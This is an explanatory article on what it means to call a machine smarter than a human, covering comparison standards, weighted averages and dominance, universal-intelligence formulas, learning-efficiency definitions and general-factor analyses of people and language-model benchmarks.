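# Comparing machine intelligence with the intelligence of individual humans

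## What "smarter than a human" can mean

Comparing machine intelligence with human intelligence means comparing how well computer systems and people do the same mental tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing a report. For decades, most comparisons covered one skill at a time, most famously chess. Comparisons have become more general with language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then do many kinds of task, including answering questions and writing prose and software. Company heads, researchers and forecasters now say that a machine is, or soon will be, smarter than any human. That claim can mean several different things, and whether it is right depends a good deal on which one they mean.

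In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would go far beyond "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the title word for a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that there might be AI "smarter than any human" by the end of that year, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

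These three descriptions are similar but differ in detail. Good's covers "all" activities, while Bostrom's covers "virtually all" domains. Good compares the machine with the cleverest people, while Bostrom writes only "humans" and doesn't specify which ones. Musk's phrase doesn't mention tasks.

### Five readings

Someone who calls a machine smarter than a human may mean that it is smarter than:

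- one named person;
- the median adult, who would stand in the middle if all adults lined up in order of ability;
- every individual alive, each taken as a whole, strengths and weaknesses together;
- the composite expert, an imaginary person who is as good at each task as the best human at that task;
- humanity acting together, with its division of labour and its accumulated knowledge.

Claims that compare AI with a single person are the easiest to pin down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of his own child, born in 2025, "I don't think he'll be smarter than AI", as reported in TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI will be smarter than humans* (2025). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower comparison. In November 2026 he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found together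 with Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified the result a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him on the collaboration: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His remark compares Claude with one person on part of one task. It is decent evidence about that task because he is an expert and was there, but it leaves open how Claude compares with him at anything else.

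How hard it is for a machine to outperform the median adult depends on the skill. Most adults have never studied number theory, so a machine can beat the median there while knowing very little. The median adult is very good at everyday skills such as following a conversation in a noisy room, which makes that standard harder to meet.

No real person matches the composite expert. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with Marie Curie in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* in which they argue that it does. Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry but was no expert in number theory. If general intelligence required top-level skill in every field, neither she nor anyone else who has ever lived would have it. This is a good argument against using the composite expert to test whether something is intelligent at all. It is a weaker argument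 against using the composite to measure a machine's progress, since a standard that no individual meets can still be useful.

Some tests of AI systems use something close to this bar. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions to which nearly 1,000 experts contributed (University of Sydney, 2026). One question involves translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, another concerns the number of paired tendons that a particular bone supports in a hummingbird, and a third concerns the closed syllables of Biblical Hebrew. Somebody can answer each of these questions, but it is very unlikely that one person could answer all three. A system with a full score would match many specialists, each in their own subject.

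Being smarter than any individual human is different from being smarter than humanity acting together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of systems "whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". In his Davos remarks, Musk predicted AI smarter than "all of humanity collectively" for 2030 or 2031, some years after AI smarter than any one human.

### Scores, averages and dominance

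A score is the number a test assigns to a performance on one task. A percentile gives that score's rank within a reference group, which is the set of people the machine is compared with. A performance at the 90th percentile beats 90% of the group. The same score can therefore be at a high percentile among adults in general and at a low one among professionals.

A weighted average turns several scores into one. Each task gets a weight for how much it counts. One multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights. For three tasks with scores $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ this gives

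$$\frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

and with equal weights it is the ordinary average.

One party dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, so judging dominance does not require weighting the tasks. Dominance is a much stricter standard than a higher average, and often neither party meets it. For example, if one person cooks well but cannot swim and another swims well but cannot cook, neither dominates the other.

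Now take three people and a machine, with invented scores out of 100 on three tasks.

| | Physics | Writing | Navigation | Plain average | Average if navigation counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 60 | 50 | 68.3 | 63.75 |
| Ben | 55 | 95 | 60 | 70 | 67.5 |
| Cy | 60 | 55 | 90 | 68.3 | 73.75 |
| Machine | 90 | 85 | 40 | 71.7 | 63.75 |
| Composite expert | 95 | 95 | 90 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

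The machine's plain average is 71.7, compared with 70 for Ben and 68.3 for Ana and Cy. By that measure, it is "smarter than any human in the group". But it dominates none of them, because Ana is better at physics, Ben is better at writing, and all three are better at navigation. The composite expert, who combines Ana's physics, Ben's writing and Cy's navigation, is more than 21 points ahead of the machine.

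The machine's lead over real people is also fragile, because it depends on an opinion about how much navigation matters. With everyone's performance unchanged, Cy moves in front once navigation counts more than 1.2 times as much as each of the other tasks. If navigation counts double, the machine drops to joint last, level with Ana at 63.75.

"The median adult" can mean either the person with the middle average score (here 68.3) or an invented person with the middle score on every task, who is also a kind of composite. In this group, the middle score is 60 in each of physics, writing and navigation. The machine scores higher than that on two of the tasks and lower on the third. But nobody in the group scores 60 on all three, and a person who did would average 60, well below all three of the real people.

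Percentiles can change the order again because they depend on rank. The machine places second of four in physics and in writing, and last in navigation. If we add up places instead of scores, so that a lower total is better, the machine and Cy each have 8, while Ana and Ben each have 7. The machine is now joint last, even though every task counts the same. Its advantage lay in large gaps, and places ignore the size of gaps. In physics it is 30 points ahead of Cy, but this puts it only one place higher.

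### Which readings follow from which

Suppose everyone agrees on the tasks and their weights and compares averages. The composite expert does at least as well as each person on every task, so its average is at least as high as anyone's. A machine with a higher average than the composite expert therefore beats every individual, and a machine that beats every individual also beats the median adult and any named person. None of these implications holds in reverse. The machine in the table beats every individual but loses heavily to the composite, and a machine that averaged 69 would beat Ana, Cy and the median total but lose to Ben. Beating one named person guarantees very little, because that person may rank anywhere.

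Under dominance, however, comparing a machine with every individual is the same as comparing it with the composite expert. If a machine does at least as well as each of Ana, Ben and Cy on every task, it must score at least 95 in physics, 95 in writing and 90 in navigation, which is the composite expert's record. The two comparisons differ only when each person is judged as a whole, so that a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

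Read literally, Good's definition sets the composite expert as the standard. His machine must far surpass *all* the intellectual activities of "any man however clever", so it has to beat Ana at physics and Cy at navigation, even though the phrase suggests a comparison with one individual at a time. Bostrom's "virtually all" is looser because it allows some exceptions without fixing how many. A machine with one bad subject might or might not qualify, depending on how finely one divides the domains. Musk's "smarter than any human" could mean a high average across domains or superiority in every one, which are very different predictions.

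Speakers sometimes move between the two within a sentence. NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on systems that are "better than humans at almost everything" and eventually "better than all humans at everything". A machine that cannot navigate could fit the first phrase but not the second, which requires it to be better than every person at every task. In the same article Musk says that AI is already smarter than humans "in some ways" and will probably be smarter "in every way" within a year or two. "In some ways" is a very low standard that even a pocket calculator meets.

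Outperforming humanity is different from outperforming the composite expert, who works alone. Humanity can split a job among thousands of people who check one another's work, and can continue it for decades after the first of them have died. Some achievements, such as building a space station, are beyond any individual. A machine could thus beat the composite expert on every task that one person can attempt and still fall short of what people manage together. A machine that beats humanity might also fail to beat the composite expert, because groups don't always hand each task to their best member. They often don't know who that is, and a chess team that votes on its moves can play worse than its strongest player.

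### People, tasks, weights and conditions

Comparing a machine with people involves four choices, made openly or by default. One is which people to compare it with. Altman said in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 that AI had gone during the year from mostly less smart to "mostly smarter" than the top of the scientific profession. The comparison is with "our smartest scientists" in The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), but with "our smartest scientist" in Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. The plural suggests comparing AI with many specialists, each in their own subject, which is close to comparing it with the composite expert. If the singular is right, AI has to beat only one person, who will be mediocre at most sciences. Altman was speaking on stage and may not have had either in mind, but anyone testing the claim would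 have to choose one.

Whether a machine counts as smarter than a human can depend on which tasks are compared. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Musk posted a verdict that the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) gives as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves everywhere without a human, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to what an 8-year-old can do untrained. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes his full reply. The two men could agree on all the facts about the proof and the cars and still reach different verdicts, because Musk was looking at a task that had defeated the best mathematicians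 for more than 150 years, and LeCun at tasks that ordinary teenagers and children manage.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a broader conclusion from this one task. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that the proof shows AI has exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. He granted that other fields also need local knowledge and context, but said "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". His argument works if tasks line up on a single scale of difficulty, so that whoever can do the hardest can do the easier ones given the relevant facts. LeCun's examples suggest that tasks don't line up this way, at least once physical tasks are included. They point to a jagged profile, in which AI is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Wang could answer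 that driving was never an intellectual field. Excluding it is defensible, but his conclusion depends on that choice.

Weights are the least visible of the four, because a plain average looks unweighted even though it weights every item equally. On a test with thousands of one-point questions, a subject with many questions counts for more than a subject with few, whether or not the test's designers had any view about its importance.

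The result of a comparison also depends on its conditions, such as how much time and preparation each side gets, which tools it may use, and how many copies of the machine may work at once. One reader answered LeCun that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training before those 20 hours. Conditions can also favor the machine. Altman said in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by running 10,000 agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) for about four days. The National could not immediately verify this. If the claim is true, one could compare the result with what one mathematician could do in four days, what one could do in a whole career, or what 10,000 could do together. The machine might well win the first comparison and lose the last.

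## Definitions of intelligence that cover both people and machines

A shared definition of intelligence would settle in advance which tasks count and how much weight each gets, and researchers have proposed several. The most ambitious is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that phrase into a formula that applies, at least in theory, to a person, a dog or a program.

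### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and switch. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this scheme.

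An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action given everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is one environment;
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer could in principle simulate, with the condition that the rewards in each never add up to more than 1;
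- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$;
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment;
- $\sum$ means that one adds up the results for all the environments, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's final score.

This is a weighted sum like the ones for Ana, Ben and Cy, except that there are infinitely many tasks and a rule sets the weights. The weight of an environment is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment halves its weight. Simple environments therefore count much more than complicated ones.

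Some rule of this kind is necessary because infinitely many tasks can't all have the same positive weight without the sum becoming infinite. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can also produce these four numbers followed by 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter conclude that an agent should, on average, gain from choosing the simple explanation, and weighting environments by simplicity has this effect. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, there is no obvious reason to prefer these weights to others.

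The formula can rank an agent very differently than its best performance would suggest. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score. It excels at chess, but chess is a complicated environment and so has little weight in the formula, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, repeats the best one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random.

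Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would score under their definition of intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a person.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure $K$ on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and a task that takes a short program on one may take a longer program on another.

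Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. On one reference machine, X has a $K$ of 2 and Y has a $K$ of 5, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.03125. On another machine, the values are swapped.

| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if K is 2 for X and 5 for Y | Score if K is 5 for X and 2 for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.231 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.038 |

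On the first machine, B's score is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.103, which is higher than A's. On the second machine, A's score is six times B's, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but pointed out that any reference machine can run programs written for any other if one adds a translator, so $K$ can't grow by more than the translator's length. That limit still allows large changes. A difference of three bits was enough to reverse the result in the table, and a 100-bit translator, tiny by the standards of ordinary software, would allow weights to shift by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between *simple* reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

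Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an unrestricted choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. Their example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. No real computer could run AIXI, but one can prove things about it. There is an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the reference machine gives that environment almost all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. By a similar method, Leike and Hutter showed that for *any* agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it very nearly the top score.

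Dropping the weights and asking which agent dominates doesn't avoid the problem either. Leike and Hutter prove that when the tasks include every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. For each agent, there is an environment that gives it the maximum reward for behaving as it would have anyway, and gives a rival nothing from the moment the rival acts differently. This is true even for an agent that does nothing, so neither an ideal machine nor any person would dominate it.

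These cases are constructed, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the reference machines behind them unnatural. Their theorems don't show that two sensible reference machines would disagree about, say, a person and a chess computer. But ruling out the bad machines requires a criterion for a natural one, and they report that the main attempt to find such a criterion failed. Allowing only machines with a short translator to some standard machine would still require someone to choose the standard. The formula therefore still depends on a choice of weights, made through the choice of reference machine, a technical detail that people are less likely to argue about.

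### The same test for people and a program

A more practical obstacle is that no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. To test a real agent, researchers have to replace $K$ with something computable and use a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) made one such attempt in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and conceded that turning the definition into a test was not straightforward.

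Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had already proposed an "anytime test" that should work for any system, biological or artificial, brilliant or inept, fast or slow. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and still get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. To achieve this, the test adapts to the examinee, much as an oral examiner asks harder questions after good answers. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had.

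They also required the environments to be balanced and informative. In the class of environments that Hernández-Orallo designed for such tests, an agent that acts at random can expect a total reward of zero, and no action can trap an agent in permanent reward or punishment. The rule against such traps excludes the kind of environment that Leike and Hutter later used against AIXI.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) built a simplified version of this test, which ignored speed and didn't adapt, and gave it to people and a program. The environments were small networks of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around each network in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The examinee could see both characters but didn't know which was which, and had to work out where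 to go. Each of the seven environments lasted between 20 and 80 steps, for a total of 350.

The human participants were 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have revealed its role. The program took the same 20 tests. It was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation.

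Rewards ran from −1 to 1. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did clearly better than random moves, which would be expected to average zero. Both tended to score lower in more complex environments, and the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.444) than for the people (−0.257).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. They thought the main fault was the weighting, because a universal distribution gives most of the probability to very simple environments, where people can't use abilities such as building on earlier knowledge or dealing with others. They wanted future tests to give more weight to environments that call on these abilities.

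I. J. Good's readers may find it a little convenient to change a test's weights after seeing who did well. It is still reasonable to doubt the test, just as one would doubt a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water. But researchers who adjust a test until people beat simple programs can't then cite the result as independent evidence that people are more intelligent than those programs.

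Twenty pairs of results are also too few for the tie to show that the two groups are equal. The program had help before the test, when the researchers tried 400 combinations of its two main settings, ran each for 1,000 practice sessions, and kept settings that suited this kind of task. The people received only written instructions, but they had decades of experience with games, screens and patterns. It's hard to say which side was better prepared, and the answer doesn't matter if the test is only meant to measure performance.

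### Learning instead of performance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He treats skill itself as only the product of this process. To judge a system's intelligence, one must consider its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it has had), and how much the new tasks differ from anything it has met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea roughly as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed.

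Chollet controls for practice and built-in knowledge because developers can use either to increase a system's skill. With unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at any number of tasks and still fail completely at the next one.

Measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns can reverse a verdict based on performance. For example, a program might score 90 out of 100 on a board game after a million practice games, while a person scores 70 after 200, with the game new to both at the start. The program is the better player, but the person has gained 0.35 points per game and the program 0.00009, which makes the person nearly 4,000 times as efficient at learning. This calculation is cruder than Chollet's own formula, which measures priors and experience with the mathematics of program length. He also gives a simpler version, in which two systems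 start with similar knowledge and go through similar experience, and the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

It is hard to decide what counts as experience. LeCun's 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours, but the reader who answered him wanted to count the 17 years before that. At 16 waking hours a day, those years contain about 99,000 hours, nearly 5,000 times as many as the driving lessons. Counting them all shrinks the teenager's advantage in efficiency by that factor, but if none of them count, a machine's general training arguably shouldn't either. Neither extreme seems right, since walking about and judging distances surely help prepare someone to drive, while learning French does not. Chollet proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that assume only a similar set of basic knowledge in both, and he applied this idea in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Unlike Legg and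 Hutter, he doesn't aim for a scale that is independent of human beings. He thinks any measure of intelligence applies to a particular range of tasks, and that people are the right reference for general AI.

Legg and Hutter had argued that efficiency doesn't belong in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right, but it is not a good objection to Chollet, who counts practice and prior knowledge rather than brain size. Most people would probably be impressed by a rat that needed fewer lessons than they did. The two definitions are also closer than they look. Universal intelligence already gives some credit for quick learning, because an agent that takes longer to understand an environment collects less reward there.

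*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a different concern, that the everyday notion of intelligence is too broad to reduce to efficiency in acquiring skills, even if such efficiency is one sign of it. Old chess masters may learn new openings slowly, but it would be odd to ignore everything they already know when judging how intelligent they are. Which definition is more useful depends on the question. Someone who wants a theorem proved has little reason to care how many papers the machine read first, but that number matters for predicting how the machine will cope with a problem unlike any in those papers.

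### Are people general?

Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, which is far more than any person could handle. Chollet grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and one colleague, 2026) goes further and argues that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way.

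Goldfeder and colleagues think people call human intelligence general either because an average educated person can do a wide range of things or because they believe a person can specialise in any task. They consider both reasons circular, because people first define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it. Evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising objects. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people do badly at other tasks but don't notice, because everyone they compare themselves with does badly too.

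Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is extraordinary by human standards but weak compared with chess programs, and it is no longer particularly difficult to write one that beats him. Since he represents the best that human adaptation has achieved in chess, humans as a species are bad at it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also report a reply, which they attribute to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and to Musk. Musk seems to have endorsed Hassabis's view, since their reference list gives the title of his post as "Demis is right". According to this reply, they have confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view, the brain is general, like a Turing machine, in the sense that it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind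 of intelligence. They don't think it is obvious that the brain resembles a Turing machine, but even if it does, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The Carlsen example supports less than Goldfeder and colleagues want it to. It shows that programs play chess better than people do, but not that people can learn only a narrow range of tasks. People invented chess, learned it and for centuries played it better than anything else on Earth, though no human ancestor needed it to survive. The comparison also judges Carlsen by his performance, while Goldfeder and colleagues recommend measuring intelligence by the speed of learning new tasks. By that standard he does much better. Legg and Hutter observed that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would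 be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly respond that a modern program can quickly relearn an altered game from scratch, but it might need far more practice games than Kasparov would.

The condition "enough time, memory and data" weakens Hassabis's reply. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory can also compute anything computable, but few people would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Learning also requires finding the right program from experience, which is a different ability from being able to run any program. Legg and Hutter noted that one can solve a hard problem with very little intelligence by trying a vast number of solutions until one works. With unlimited time, the difference between clever and dull learners mostly disappears, yet people usually mean that difference when they call someone intelligent.

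The point about the tiny fraction of possible problems applies to every physical system, including any machine that anyone will ever build, so it can't be used to distinguish a narrow mind from a broad one. Most of those problems are also of no interest, like memorising a particular list of a trillion random digits. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that the limit applies to every system and call universal generality a myth. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because strong performance across all computable environments would take unlimited resources. They overlook the weights, $2^{-K}$, which shrink so fast that an agent can get most of the available score from a limited number of fairly simple environments. Leike and Hutter prove that agents that could run on an ordinary computer can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score, but their proof uses a gigantic look-up table,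 so the objection has some force in practice.

Once Hassabis and LeCun drop the extreme readings of "general", they disagree about little. Hassabis can agree that people have limits, and LeCun has never denied that people can learn to do many things. They could then compare people with machines by the range of useful tasks each can learn and how much practice each needs.

Goldfeder and colleagues suggest something close to this, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. To meet the first condition, a machine must in effect beat the composite expert, but it has time to learn each subject first. The second condition depends on what counts as useful, which they leave open, mentioning economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria.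 If a machine quickly learned to predict protein shapes but never learned to fold laundry, a drug company might consider it very capable, while a hotel might consider it much less so.

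## Whether abilities can be combined into one number

All the definitions so far require someone to choose tasks or weights. That choice matters less if people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If people who are good at physics were nearly always good at writing and navigation too, almost any weights would rank the same people highest, and a single number would capture most of the difference between them. Ana, Ben and Cy had the opposite pattern, which is why their ranking changed so easily.

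### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a high score on one test goes with neither high nor low scores on the other. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests taken by people.

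To look for a general factor, a researcher starts with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. She rescales the columns so that each has an average of 0 and the same variance (a measure of how widely scores spread), and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. She uses these correlations to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across test-takers. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. If this component accounts for a large share of the table's total variance, one number per person reproduces much of the table.

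In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$. With $K$ tests, the weights are then equal and the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If 12 tests each correlate with one another at 0.47, a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*, explains 51% of the variance in scores. Human data give similar results. Krakauer (2026) cites a usual range of 40 to 60% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Ilić and Gignac cite 40 to 50%.

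The formula also shows that using fewer tests makes the factor look stronger. Four tests with the same correlation of 0.47 would give 60%, and even four uncorrelated tests would give 25%.

A strong general factor doesn't have to come from a single mental capacity. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will also correlate if each draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. Which explanation is right makes little difference for ranking people, but it matters more for machines, because there is no particular reason to expect a machine's small abilities to overlap the way people's do.

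### The same analysis on language models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as the test-takers. In March 2024 they collected the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They used a method related to principal component analysis that also allowed for a narrower factor, shared by the reading and knowledge tests.

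The general factor was stronger than it usually is among people, but part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which makes scores less noisy and correlations higher. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, which a broad human test battery would include.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI systems). More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores.

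He then divided the models by release date, using four of these benchmarks and leaving out science.

| Release date | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained ever larger models on more data, and later specialised. The last row is very weak evidence for this because it covers only four models, which is too few for a significance test. With so few, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. The drop between the first two periods has better support, since it also appears when science is included (from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period). But the benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When most models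 score close to the maximum on a test, more of the remaining difference between them is noise, and correlations can fall even if no company has specialised.

He also reports that, after subtracting the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five core benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. However, the negative correlations follow mostly from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. Five such remainders with similar variances will have an average correlation of about −0.25, even if no skill comes at another's expense.

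### Why a factor among products is weaker evidence

If newer models are better at everything, any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample of old and new models, even if the skills have nothing else in common. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Krakauer tested for this effect by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time explains part of the general factor among models but not most of it.

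Other causes are harder to adjust for. Models learn from overlapping internet text, which may give them the same strengths and gaps. Developers also know which benchmarks journalists and customers look at, and can work on all of them at once. Schools teach to the test too, but developers can also redesign a model between tests.

The models in such samples are also less independent than people. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and noted that many were modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. This is a bit like testing 4,000 people from a few dozen families as if they were unrelated. Ilić and Gignac removed many near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names, but a developer can give a closely related model a completely new name.

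Model size may also explain much of the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between these groups was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but this seems too strong, because size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in his dominant factor, and a correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find among people. Even if size explained the whole factor, models' abilities would still be correlated, and size would be the reason.

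Among models, one number summarizes the usual benchmarks fairly well, but this doesn't help much in comparing a model with a person. Speed and price may be correlated among cars, and also among boats, but neither correlation helps anyone decide whether a particular car is better than a particular boat.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Examiners often need to compare people who answered different questions. Item response theory does this by placing test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a common version, which Kearns describes, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

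$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where

- $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability;
- $b$ is the question's difficulty;
- $a$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty level;
- $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly.

On a question with five options, $c$ is 0.2, so a test-taker whose ability matches the difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If $a$ is 1, someone two units more able has a 90% chance and someone two units less able has a 30% chance. Researchers find the abilities and question values that best fit a record of right and wrong answers.

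The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set it out for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This is only about a fifth of all the possible combinations, but the method can still compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models connect them.

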